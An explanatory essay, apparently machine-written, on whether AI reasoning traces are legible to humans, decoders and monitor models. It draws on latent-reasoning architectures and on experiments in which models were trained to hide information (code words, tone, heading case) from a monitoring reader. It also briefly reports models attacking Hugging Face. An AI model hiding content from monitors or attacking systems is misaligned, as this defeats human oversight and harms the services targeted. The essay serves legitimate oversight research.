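# Legibility of reasoning as relative to the reader: humans, trained decoders and monitor models

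## Reasoning in text, reasoning in latent states, and what "legible" has meant

Many AI language models work through a problem in steps before they answer, and the record of those steps is called a trace. In the systems most people use, the trace is largely ordinary text that anyone with access can read. In some research systems, it is a sequence of vectors, long lists of numbers that the model passes from one step to the next without turning them into words. The legibility of a trace is how well a given reader can extract its content for a given purpose. That reader may be a person, a second model or a program trained for the job.

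Developers care about legibility mostly because they read traces to find out what their models are doing. OpenAI says that reading traces helped it catch misaligned behaviour while training a new model (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). After several OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had few ways other than reading traces to piece together what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford, policy director at the think tank AI Policy Network (interviewed in Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

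### From hidden state to word

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector that stands for it inside the model. A stack of layers transforms these vectors, and the vector that leaves the top layer at the latest position is the last hidden state. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write the whole step in two lines:

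Hₜ = Transformer(Eₜ)

P(next token) = softmax(W hₜ)

Eₜ is the sequence of embeddings up to position t, Hₜ is the set of hidden states that the layers compute from it, and hₜ is the last of these. The matrix W turns hₜ into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into a probability distribution. The system draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, looks up its embedding and runs the layers again.

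Drawing a token discards a lot of information. Huginn, a research model described below, has hidden states of 5,280 numbers each and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token conveys at most 16 bits. Later positions can still use what each layer computed at earlier positions, but information only moves up through the stack of layers. Only the chosen token carries a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom.

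Hashim describes a model's depth as how far it can think in a single step. Even the best models cannot solve a complex problem in one step, so they write an intermediate result, read it back in and continue from there. A trace written in text tokens before the final answer is called a chain of thought. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives a small example. Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and the model must work out how long she spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written trace is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. By the time the model has to add, 30 and 40 are already in its input.

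### Passing the state on directly

Hao and colleagues' method, Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), removes the step of drawing a token. A special token switches the model into latent mode, where the last hidden state becomes the next input in place of a token's embedding, so the input sequence runs e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁ and so on. A second special token switches the model back to text. Hao and colleagues mostly fixed the number of latent steps in advance. The model writes nothing in latent mode, but a researcher can still apply W and softmax to a latent state to see which words score highest. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this on the puzzle question, they found 30, 40 and 70 at the top, in that order.

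Coconut's training starts with solutions written as ordinary chains of thought. At stage k, latent steps replace the first k written steps, and the loss is computed only on the remaining text. Hao and colleagues stress that this doesn't push a latent state to encode the text it replaced, only to help the model predict what comes afterwards.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) feeds the state back in nearly the same way, but first passes it through a small trained two-layer network. The training differs more, because one model learns two tasks at once. As teacher it writes out the solution, and as student it takes six latent steps and then answers. A penalty pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". It does not match the earlier latent steps to written ones. On GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems, a CODI version of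 the small model GPT-2 scored 43.7%, against 44.1% for the same model trained to write its steps and 34.1% for Coconut. With the larger Llama 3.2 1B, CODI trailed written reasoning by more, scoring 55.6% against 61.6%.

A model with latent steps does not necessarily reason in them. Hao and colleagues argue that one latent state can hold several candidate next steps, so the model explores them side by side. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent steps short in Coconut and CODI models and found that, even with no latent steps, answers almost never changed on two logic datasets, including the one Hao and colleagues had built for this purpose. They attribute the earlier gains to the training. On arithmetic, the models did need at least some of their latent steps.

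Huginn takes a different route. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, split the stack into a prelude P, a recurrent block R and a coda C, and run the middle block in a loop:

e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

p = C(sᵣ)

The loop starts from a random state s₀ and takes in the embedded input e on every pass. The coda turns the final state into next-token probabilities p. Huginn has eight distinct layers (two before the loop, four in it and two in the coda), but with 32 passes the computation is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep.

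All of this happens before any token comes out. Coconut's latent states take up places in the sequence where words would have been, while Huginn's come between one word and the next. Huginn can still write a chain of thought, and its accuracy seems to depend on doing so. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the model answer GSM8K questions without written steps. It got 4.93% right with 32 passes, and using more passes, up to 256, did not improve on that. With written steps it got 24.87% or 38.13% right, depending on how strictly they graded the format of the answer.

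Some methods feed back something between a word and a raw latent state. SoftThinking, which *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses as a baseline alongside Coconut, feeds back a mixture of vocabulary embeddings weighted by their probabilities. This keeps information about the alternatives that sampling a single token would discard.

### Widely used models in late 2026

No widely used model is known to reason mainly in latent states. Leading models before September 2026 wrote their reasoning in English, as Chivers (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced for paying ChatGPT users and developers, comes closest to being an exception. Kahn reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth, the looping technique found in Huginn, in part of Astra's architecture, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use to keep the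 reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim takes this to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, which seems right if Pachocki's figure is accurate. A few days after the release, Raschka (2026) still called the architectural details rumors in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

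OpenAI's safety overview nonetheless states that Astra's monitorability, roughly how much a monitor can tell about its behaviour, has decreased relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear how much of the decrease comes from looping, and Pachocki had said he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) lists some architectural changes among the things that improve reasoning without a written chain of thought. The public evidence suggests that Astra still reasons in text but does more computation between words, which makes it very different from a scaled-up Coconut.

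### Legibility, coverage, faithfulness, monitorability

Go back to Carmen's puzzles, and suppose that someone had left the answer key in the prompt. The model copies 70 from the key and then writes:

10 × 3 = 30. 5 × 8 = 40. 30 + 40 = 70.

A person who knows arithmetic can follow every line, so the trace is legible to that person. It also has full coverage, because no step is missing. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use "coverage" for whether a chain of thought contains all the reasoning needed to reach the final output.

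Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. This trace is not faithful, because the answer came from the key. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of the model's behaviour from what it observes, so it depends on which property the monitor is trying to predict. The three lines are enough to check whether 70 is correct, but they are misleading if the monitor is trying to find out whether the model cheated, because they make it look as if the model worked out the answer itself.

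Small edits to the trace can change one of the other properties without changing the rest. Deleting the middle sum leaves the trace just as readable but lowers its coverage. If the product is changed to 5 × 8 = 45 and the mistake is carried through to 75, the trace is wrong but still legible, since Emmons and colleagues state explicitly that legibility does not measure whether the reasoning is any good. Converting the correct version to Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols, makes it impossible for a person to follow but does not reduce its coverage. Under their scheme, a completely illegible trace gets full marks for coverage if an expert who decodes it finds all the steps.

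In the Carmen example, faithfulness fails because the example is set up that way. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly in a real model, because nobody can yet fully interpret the model's internal computation as a reasoning process. This is part of their case for measuring legibility and coverage instead.

### Four definitions and the readers they assume

Researchers have not agreed on what "legible" means. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) say that earlier work defines the word inconsistently, and they propose their own definition.

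Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the most formal definition of legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They start from the idea of reasoning that is "clear and easy to check" and use two models, a prover that writes solutions and a smaller verifier that judges them. Completeness means that a helpful prover produces correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same family, including one trained to fool it. When both hold well enough, the helpful prover is "legible to the verifier". The definition does not cover how the prover arrived at its solution, which Kirchner and colleagues treat separately as explainability.

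Roytburg and colleagues test whether a strong model's reasoning trace is useful to a weaker model. They give the weaker model increasingly long prefixes of the trace, from the first few percent of the steps to the whole trace, and record whether it can finish the problem correctly from each one. Their main score is the average over all prefixes. A fluent trace that skips steps only a strong model could fill in would tend to score badly.

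| Work | When reasoning counts as legible | Assumed reader |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | The verifier accepts correct solutions and rejects incorrect ones, even those meant to deceive it. | A weak verifier model, as a proxy for people |
| Emmons and colleagues | A person can read and follow the reasoning, in the language of the prompt. | A human with the user's language abilities |
| Jose (2025), in Roytburg and colleagues' account | A judge finds no semantically meaningless text. | An AI judge |
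| Roytburg and colleagues | A weaker model can continue from part of the trace to the right answer. | A weaker model |

These definitions can give different results for the same text. Suppose a model answers an English question after reasoning in clear, correct Chinese. Under the rubric of Emmons and colleagues, the trace gets the lowest legibility score because the person who asked is presumed unable to read it. A judge looking for meaningless text would find none, and a weaker model that had learned Chinese could pick up the reasoning halfway and finish it. Kirchner and colleagues' definition can't be applied to a single trace, because it also depends on what a dishonest prover could get the same verifier to accept.

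The reader can change even within one study. Emmons and colleagues define legibility in terms of a human reader but score it with an autorater, a language model prompted to grade traces. They expect some monitors to need less from a trace than a human does, so they treat their scores as a lower bound on monitorability in general.

All four definitions developed around written reasoning, but the choice of reader matters even more for latent states. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a model's internal vectors as opaque to a human reader, and propose that a tool for translating them into language would make them "directly legible". The tool would not change the numbers in those vectors. Is legibility then a property of the trace itself, or only of the trace together with a particular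 reader?

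## Whether legibility belongs to the trace or to the trace and its reader

Legibility can depend on the reader as well as the trace. A person cannot read latent states, for example, but a suitable program sometimes can. People rarely say who the reader is when they call a chain of thought clear or garbled, just as they rarely do when they call handwriting legible. Leaving the reader out is mostly harmless, but it can mislead for some written traces and is little help with latent states.

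### Legible as glass is fragile

If a trace is in grammatical English, states its steps and uses words in their usual senses, anyone can describe these features without mentioning a reader, and they explain why people can follow it. On this view, legibility belongs to the trace in the way that fragility belongs to a wine glass. The glass is fragile even in a padded box, because it would break if someone dropped it under normal conditions. Similarly, a trace is legible if a normal reader would be able to follow it, even if a particular person can't because they never learned English.

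*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) defends a view of this kind about computer simulations, treating opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. When philosophers call simulations opaque without saying to whom, Beisbart suggests reading this as opaque to a human being, or a scientist, of average abilities, since they don't mean that a particular person has trouble with them. The exact average doesn't matter, because simulations count as opaque wherever one sets it.

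This view correctly separates ignorance of what a trace contains from illegibility. If a model's trace sits in a log file that nobody has opened, nobody knows what is in it, yet it may be perfectly clear. Beisbart makes the general point that opacity can't be what keeps someone from knowing a thing unless there is a barrier to their knowing it.

Beisbart also worries about arbitrariness. If opacity depends on which parts of a process an agent wants to know about, a process stops being opaque to anyone who doesn't care about its parts. Applied to traces, this means a careless developer could make any trace count as legible by picking a reader who needs to know little enough about it.

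### A reader and a time in the definition

Beisbart argues against the definition of opacity in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys holds that simulations are essentially opaque to people, because most involve computations too fast and too complex for any person or group to go through.

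The relevant elements can differ between agents. In Humphreys's example, one agent regards a step in a mathematical proof as part of the justification, while another finds it so trivial that it could be left out. Similarly, in Carmen's puzzles, an adult who reads only "30 + 40 = 70" can supply the two multiplications, but a child who hasn't learned the times tables needs to see them written out.

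Opacity in this sense can also change while the process stays the same. San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that a process that is opaque to an agent now may become transparent to them as they learn. Two agents with different knowledge can also find the same process opaque to different degrees. If a process is essentially opaque to an agent, their capacities rule out full knowledge of it however much they learn.

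Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering, and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to language models, and notes that neither users nor engineers can currently survey the steps behind an output in real time. "In real time" adds a time limit to Humphreys's definition, in which t is only the moment at which X does or doesn't know. An engineer with six months might be able to survey many more of the steps than one who has to approve the output within a second.

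Humphreys's definition is about processes, but a trace is only a record of a process, and not always a faithful one. The elements that matter for legibility are those in the trace.

Even with that adjustment, the definition wrongly makes the contents of the unopened log file opaque to everyone. The obvious repair is to ask what X could get from the trace with a given amount of time and training, whether or not X has looked. This keeps Beisbart's idea of a disposition, but the definition still refers to X. Beisbart's version also involves a reader, because the resistance it describes is resistance to humans, but this reader goes unmentioned because the average human is so familiar.

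Normal readers don't always get everything from a well-written trace that another reader could, so leaving this reader out is not always harmless. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarise made-up loan applications, using the word "employment" for English applicants and "job" for Welsh ones. In this data, nationality settled the loan decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. The trained model recovered the decision from such summaries every time, while a second model, trained only on ordinary summaries, got 73% right. The summaries' grammar and vocabulary are normal, so a person could read one without difficulty and still miss the applicant's nationality, which settles the decision.

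### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define a measure of how much information a particular reader can extract. They begin with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Shannon information, the standard measure, is how much one thing reduces an ideal predictor's uncertainty about another. The messages contain a lot of Shannon information about the opponent's plans because someone with infinite computing power could decrypt them, but an analyst without that power may learn nothing from them.

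Let Y be what the reader wants to know and Z the trace. The reader has a family V of prediction rules. Each rule f takes either the trace or nothing at all (∅) and assigns a probability to every possible value of Y. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 0 for a correct and certain prediction, 1 bit for an even guess between two options, and more for a confident mistake. Xu and colleagues then define:

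Hᵥ(Y) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y), over rules f in V

Hᵥ(Y | Z) = lowest average of −log₂ f[Z](Y), over rules f in V

Iᵥ(Z → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | Z)

Iᵥ is the usable information in Z about Y for a reader limited to the rules in V. Xu and colleagues require V to include rules that ignore the trace, so a reader can always do at least as well with the trace as without it, and Iᵥ is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, Iᵥ equals the Shannon information.

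Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, then writes "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Without the word, no reader can do better than an even guess, which costs 1 bit. With it, three readers do differently:

| Reader | Penalty without the word | Penalty with the word | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the code | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Is right 90% of the time and puts 90% on each guess | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
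| Doesn't know the code | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

The middle penalty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47. The Shannon information is 1 bit in every row, because the word fully determines the result of the toss. The word on the paper is also the same in every row, so the difference between rows must come from the reader.

Computation on Z can raise its usable information about Y, even though the data processing inequality states that it cannot raise Z's Shannon information about Y. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. The plain and encrypted texts have the same Shannon information about anything one might predict, but a class of language-processing rules can extract almost no usable information from the encrypted text and much more after decryption. In the coin example, replacing "Sun" with "heads" raises the third reader's usable information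 from 0 to 1 bit. A working tool for translating latent states into sentences would raise a person's usable information in the same way.

Penalties based on logarithms are awkward for comparing language models, though. If the second reader above put 99% on each guess while still being right 90% of the time, the gain would drop from 0.53 to about 0.32 bits, even though the guesses were the same. Anwar and colleagues note that comparisons between models based on log-probabilities are brittle and sensitive to differences in style. They replace the penalty with any score u that suits the purpose:

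Uᵥ(Y | X) = highest average of u(Y, d[X]), over rules d in V

Uᵥ(Y | X, Z) = highest average of u(Y, d[X, Z]), over rules d in V

Iᵥ(Z → Y | X) = Uᵥ(Y | X, Z) − Uᵥ(Y | X)

Here X is whatever the reader has besides the trace, such as the problem statement, and d is a rule for giving an answer of any kind. If u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Iᵥ is the increase in accuracy from the trace. The three coin readers gain 50, 40 and 0 percentage points. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a French text, which may contain a lot of Shannon information but be useless to a family of rules that only handles English.

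### The gap between two readers

Anwar and colleagues developed this measure to study steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. The usual way to detect it is to compare a suspect text with innocent ones. That doesn't work well for models' reasoning, because nobody has a collection of traces known to be innocent. They compare readers instead. The Receiver knows the code, if there is one. The Sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't. The gap between them is

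Δ(Z) = I(Receiver) − I(Sentinel)

and the normalised gap is

Δ̃(Z) = 1 − I(Sentinel) / I(Receiver)

A normalised gap of 0 means both readers gain equally from the trace, and 1 means only the Receiver gains. The gap is undefined when the Receiver gains nothing, and it can be negative if the Sentinel gains more than the Receiver.

The choice of score still matters after normalising. If Receiver is the reader who knows the Sun/Moon code and Sentinel is the reader who is right 90% of the time, the normalised gap is 1 − 40/50 = 0.2 in accuracy and 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 in bits. Neither is the true gap, so anyone who reports a gap has to state which score they used.

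A gap between readers also doesn't prove that anyone has hidden anything. Anwar and colleagues show this with a signal that is just Y, either 0 or 1, plus random noise. A reader who picks a sensible threshold guesses Y correctly about 69% of the time, while one who can only answer "1" is right half the time. The gap is 19 points even though the signal contains no hidden code. The gap is therefore a limited test for steganography unless the two readers are well matched on open material. This is less of a problem for legibility, since a trace that a reader can't use is illegible to that reader whether or not anyone intended it.

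### Scrambled words and code words

Anwar and colleagues first tested the measure with ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, wrote reasoning traces for several sets of problems, including GSM8k and CoinFlip, in which the model has to work out which side a coin shows after a series of flips. The Receiver was the same model reading its own original trace. The Sentinels read a version with some of the words in ROT13. Because the cipher doesn't change digits, the researchers first had all the numbers spelled out in words.

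Sentinels' accuracy, in percent, fell as the share of scrambled words rose:

| What the Sentinel saw | GSM8k, 14B model | GSM8k, 3B model | CoinFlip, 14B model | CoinFlip, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 32.2 | 14.7 | 51.6 | 51.1 |
| Problem and plain trace | 91.7 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Half the words scrambled | 67.3 | 49.0 | 90.6 | 82.3 |
| 80% scrambled | 39.2 | 21.6 | 73.4 | 69.3 |
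| All words scrambled | 27.6 | 14.3 | 50.5 | 59.4 |

With half the words scrambled, the 14B Sentinel gained about 35 points on GSM8k and the Receiver about 59, a normalised gap of 0.41. With all the words scrambled, the Sentinel did worse than with no trace. Anwar and colleagues count that as a gain of zero, reasoning that a reader can ignore a trace.

The smaller model gained more from plain GSM8k traces than the larger one (78 points against 59) because it started much lower. Both ended up with about 92% of the answers right. A large gain therefore doesn't always mean that a model reads traces well, since it may only reflect a low starting score.

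These results apply only to quick reading, since the prompts told the models to answer immediately and the researchers allowed them at most ten tokens. Given time, a person could decode every word of a ROT13 trace by hand. The Receiver got the original text and had nothing to decode, so the experiment tests the measure and leaves open whether models can reason in ROT13.

A second experiment used readers that had learned a code. Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model on CoinFlip. One reasoned in ordinary words, one wrote Sun for heads and Moon for tails, and the third used either Sun or East for heads and either Moon or West for tails. Each version then read traces written by the others.

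On the four-word traces, the version that had written them gained 52 points. The version trained in ordinary words gained about 4, a normalised gap of 0.92, and the version that knew only the code words Sun and Moon gained 37, a gap of 0.29. The ordinary-words version did better on the two-word traces, where its gap was 0.70. It lacked two code words there, as the Sun and Moon version did on the four-word traces, but its gap was more than twice as large. The number of unknown words is evidently a poor guide to how much a reader will lose.

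The gap of 0.70 also means that a model not trained on the code still got about 30% of the available gain, whereas the idealised reader in the coin table gets none. Some of that gain may come from the prompt, whose template included a short description of the trace's style. For Sun/Moon traces, the description mentioned that these words replaced heads and tails.

More reading time helped too. Anwar and colleagues made Sentinels reason for longer about the Sun/Moon traces by appending the word "Wait" whenever they were about to stop. The gap shrank as the token allowance grew, for both the 3B and the 14B model. A model with more time might solve the coin puzzle itself, so the researchers instructed it not to. They also checked how often its reasoning stated what Sun and Moon meant, and this became more frequent as the allowance grew. Their prompt included an instruction to decode any code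 words, so the result shows that more time can help a reader who already suspects a code.

Changing the text can make a trace more legible, just as changing the reader can. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to paraphrase the four-word traces so that the ordinary-words version could use them, without reducing the original writer's gain. The ordinary-words reader's gain rose from about 4 points to 48, and the writer's stayed at 51. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the writer's answers made almost no difference. The reader was the same before and after, so the whole improvement came from features of the text. Such features matter, as the view that puts legibility in the trace holds, but they matter because of what a particular reader can do with them.

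### One trace, two questions

Anwar and colleagues also scrambled traces without spelling out the numbers, so the words became gibberish but the digits stayed readable. They asked two questions about the same traces: what the answer to the problem was, and whether the trace mentioned that the model was under evaluation. For the second question, they had inserted into about half of the traces a remark such as "I am in evaluation mode", followed by a comment on being watched.

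On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, scrambling every word lowered answer accuracy only from 70% to 68%, but accuracy at detecting the remarks fell from 87% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. On GSM8k, answer accuracy hardly fell (it was about 90% with every word scrambled), while detection of the remarks was down to 51% with 80% of the words scrambled. A person glancing at one of these traces would probably call it illegible, but a model can get the answer from it almost as often as from the original.

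Another of their experiments found a similar pattern without a cipher. They trained a model to describe English loan applicants in a negative tone and Welsh ones in a positive tone, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. The trained model and an untrained version of it both predicted the loan decision from these summaries with about 88% accuracy. The code relied on tone, which any capable language model picks up. But neither model could extract the applicant's nationality from the summaries, even though nationality had determined the tone.

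A reader can also check a trace without understanding it. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. She may still not grasp how the steps fit together, or what would have happened if one of them had gone wrong. Similarly, a reader of a long mathematical trace could be able to confirm every line but unable to say why the method works. That trace is legible for catching arithmetic errors, but much less so for predicting what the model would do with a slightly different problem.

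Anwar and colleagues prove that scoring a trace on a finite list of questions cannot rule out hidden content. For any such list, a writer can encrypt information that has no bearing on the listed questions. The two readers then score equally on every listed question but differ on a question about the hidden information. Longer lists help because they leave less room for such information. But without a stated purpose, "legible" would have to cover an endless list of questions.

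### The unlimited reader

One could object that legibility means nothing if it depends on the reader, because every trace has some reader who can get everything out of it, which makes every trace legible to somebody. Xu and colleagues' definition seems open to this objection, since an encrypted message is as informative as a plain one if V contains every possible rule.

Part of the objection is wrong even for readers with unlimited computing power, because they also need the right background knowledge. In a variant of the coin example, the writer puts Sun if today's toss matches yesterday's and Moon if it doesn't. A reader who knows yesterday's result gains 1 bit about today's. Without knowing yesterday's result, even an unlimited reader gains nothing, because the two words are equally likely whichever way today's coin landed. Anwar and colleagues use this construction, with encryption added,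 to prove that a gap can be zero in one setting and appear once both readers have a further piece of information.

The same point applies to a reader in the original example who knows that Sun and Moon stand for heads and tails but not which is which. This reader could follow either rule, so V contains both. The definition takes the lowest penalty in V, which belongs to the correct rule, and so assigns the reader the full bit. But the reader can only guess when shown a single word. In this case, V describes what the reader could do after learning the code.

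Limiting the reader solves this problem. One limit is capacity, which V already expresses. Another is the number of labelled examples, meaning traces the reader sees together with the correct value of Y before the test. A reader with no labelled examples reads at sight. The third limit is time, or for a model, the number of tokens it may use. The reader who is unsure about Sun and Moon gains 0 bits at sight and 1 bit after a single labelled example, provided the writer uses the code consistently.

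Examples matter for capable readers in particular, since a rich enough family of rules can fit anything. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far usable information measured on N examples can be from its true value. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|true Iᵥ − measured Iᵥ| ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R measures how flexible the family is, roughly how well its rules can fit pure noise in N examples, and B limits how extreme the log-probabilities may be. Both terms usually shrink in proportion to 1/√N. A very flexible reader has a large R, so it needs many examples before a high score is informative, while a very simple reader may miss information that is present. Anyone who trains a decoder on latent states has this problem, and needs control tests to establish whether the decoder found the information in the states or learned it during training.

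A reader can also fail to read a trace at sight for a fairly trivial reason. In one version of the loan experiment, the code was in the headings, which were all capitals for English applicants and all lower case for Welsh ones. The Sentinel got only 48% of decisions right, far below the roughly 70% that the finances alone should have allowed. The summaries were longer and more hedged than the ones it had learned from, and it approved everyone by default. It reached 65% when Anwar and colleagues asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, so the at-sight score had made the trace look much less legible to this reader than it was.

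With limits in place, the objection is much weaker. A trace encrypted with RSA is illegible to every realistic reader without the private key, however long they work at it. A person with an afternoon can read a ROT13 trace, but a model that must answer within ten tokens can't. San Pedro draws the same distinction between what an agent hasn't learned yet and what its nature rules out, but in practice the available time and tokens matter as much as the agent's nature. A monitor that must review thousands of traces an hour is in effect a weaker reader than the same model with a day for each.

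### Different levels, different orders

Beisbart's worry about arbitrariness remains. If every reader gets a different score, whether we can say that one trace is more legible than another depends on how the readers differ.

Suppose one reader gains 90 points from trace A, 60 from B and 30 from C, while a weaker reader gains 50, 30 and 10. Both gain most from A and least from C. If every reader ranked the traces this way, we could call A more legible than B without saying to whom. Fragility works this way for most purposes. A hammer does more damage than a pebble, but either will damage a wine glass more than a saucepan.

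The ROT13 results fit the pattern. Anwar and colleagues tried 14 levels of scrambling on three sets of problems, and although the 3B and 14B models often gained very different amounts, the order of any two levels was never reversed between them. This isn't a demanding test, because each version is the same kind of trace with more of its words scrambled, and it would be strange if any reader gained more from the more scrambled one. Comparing traces written by different models is a harder test, though experiments with several weak models as readers have so far found fairly stable rankings there too.

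Disagreement about which traces are more legible is easy to confuse with disagreement about which reader does better. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher, ordinary GPT-4.1 models got more out of the traces than the newer GPT-5 did, partly because GPT-5 often returned an empty response. In the "employment"/"job" experiment, the model that knew the code scored 100% on the original summaries, compared with 73% for the other model. After an aggressive paraphrase, it scored 38%, compared with about 70% for the other. So neither general ability nor knowledge of a code makes one reader better on every trace. But the two readers in the second experiment agreed on which traces were more legible, since both did better with the originals than with the paraphrases, the first by a wide margin and the second very slightly.

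Readers can also rank the traces in opposite orders. Given a clear English trace and an equally clear Chinese one, a person who reads only English will rank the English trace first, while a person who reads only Chinese will rank it last. Averaging or rescaling their ratings can't establish which trace is more legible independently of a reader, so the comparison has to specify one. A single reader's ranking can also reverse when the question changes. A trace with scrambled words and intact digits is more legible than one with intact words and no digits if the reader wants the answer to a sum, but less legible if the reader wants to know whether the model suspected it was being tested.

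So traces can be ranked without naming a reader only within a group of readers who agree on the order. Much of the first view still holds, because English speakers who can do arithmetic will agree about many traces and can call them clear or garbled among themselves. Anwar and colleagues similarly suggest fixing the Sentinel in their own measure as a human auditor, or a model that approximates human comprehension, if the aim is for people to be able to oversee the reasoning. The score would still be relative to a reader, but everyone would know who that reader is and have a reason to choose it. Fixing the reader also answers the worry about arbitrary interests, as long as developers name the reader and the question before they see the results.

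Text and latent states differ more in the way the English and Chinese traces do than in the way the levels of ROT13 do. A person can learn a good deal from a written trace but nothing from a list of 5,280 numbers. A small program trained to extract an intermediate result from those numbers can recover some information from them, but it can't take a sentence as input.

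## Why reasoning in text seems readable without a decoder

A written trace also leaves the model as a list of numbers, one for each token. Software looks up each number in the tokenizer's table, which pairs it with a short string of characters, and joins the strings together. The reader then uses their knowledge of the language to understand the text. So text does have a decoder, but people overlook it because the table comes with the model and they learned the language long ago.

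### The table and the language

Suppose a model writes the last line of Carmen's puzzle, 30 + 40 = 70, and its five tokens have the numbers 1130, 489, 1871, 284 and 2154. A person who saw only those numbers would learn nothing about sudokus. The developer could renumber the whole vocabulary, as long as they rearranged the embeddings and the rows of W to match. The model would do the same computation as before, with identical hidden states, but anyone who used the old table to turn its tokens into text would see unrelated words.

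Developers set the table that maps token numbers to strings before they train the model. They need it to turn prompts into numbers, so nobody has to build it just to read reasoning traces. Latent states have no such table, because training produces the vectors without anyone assigning strings to them.

Learning a language takes far more work than looking up a table. People spend years learning to read, and more years learning the arithmetic or chemistry that a trace may contain. They do this long before they see a trace, so no measurement of its legibility includes that work. An English speaker reads an English trace at sight, with no labelled examples, and can use the same knowledge for every model that writes English.

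A reader who has the table and knows English can still misread a model that uses words in unusual senses, such as the one that wrote "Sun" for heads. Text is easy to read only if the model keeps to ordinary usage, and training can make that more or less likely.

### What keeps the words ordinary

A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of human writing. To do this well, it has to put "therefore" where people put it and 70 after "30 + 40 =". When it later writes out its reasoning, it starts from these habits, so its words mostly mean what they meant to the people who wrote the training text.

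Developers can reinforce this by fine-tuning the model on readable examples of reasoning. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without this step. It went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on readable reasoning first and added a reward for language consistency:

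language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

DeepSeek rewarded its model for the share of words in a reasoning trace that were in the target language. If the target is English, a 200-word trace with ten Chinese words scores 0.95. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered performance, according to a passage from its report quoted in the comments on *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025). The reward doesn't measure whether the words make sense, so "Marinade parted illusions" would get a perfect score and a lucid trace in Chinese would get 0.

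Common reinforcement learning methods also penalise a model for moving too far from the probabilities it started with, which keeps its wording close to the earlier model's. A commenter on 1a3orn's post notes that this starting point can change, because developers may train in several rounds, each starting from the result of the last.

Even ordinary wording can carry a hidden code. Another commenter points out that a model could call a plan firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart, and a choice among eight words can convey 3 bits without a reader noticing. 1a3orn replies that these words already differ in meaning, so a model has little reason to give them a second, hidden meaning. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to strengthen patterns that a model already has, and researchers have found it hard to teach models to reason in hidden codes even when they try. Such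 a code is therefore unlikely to develop by accident, though the loan experiment described earlier shows that training can produce one when the reward favours it.

### What loosens them

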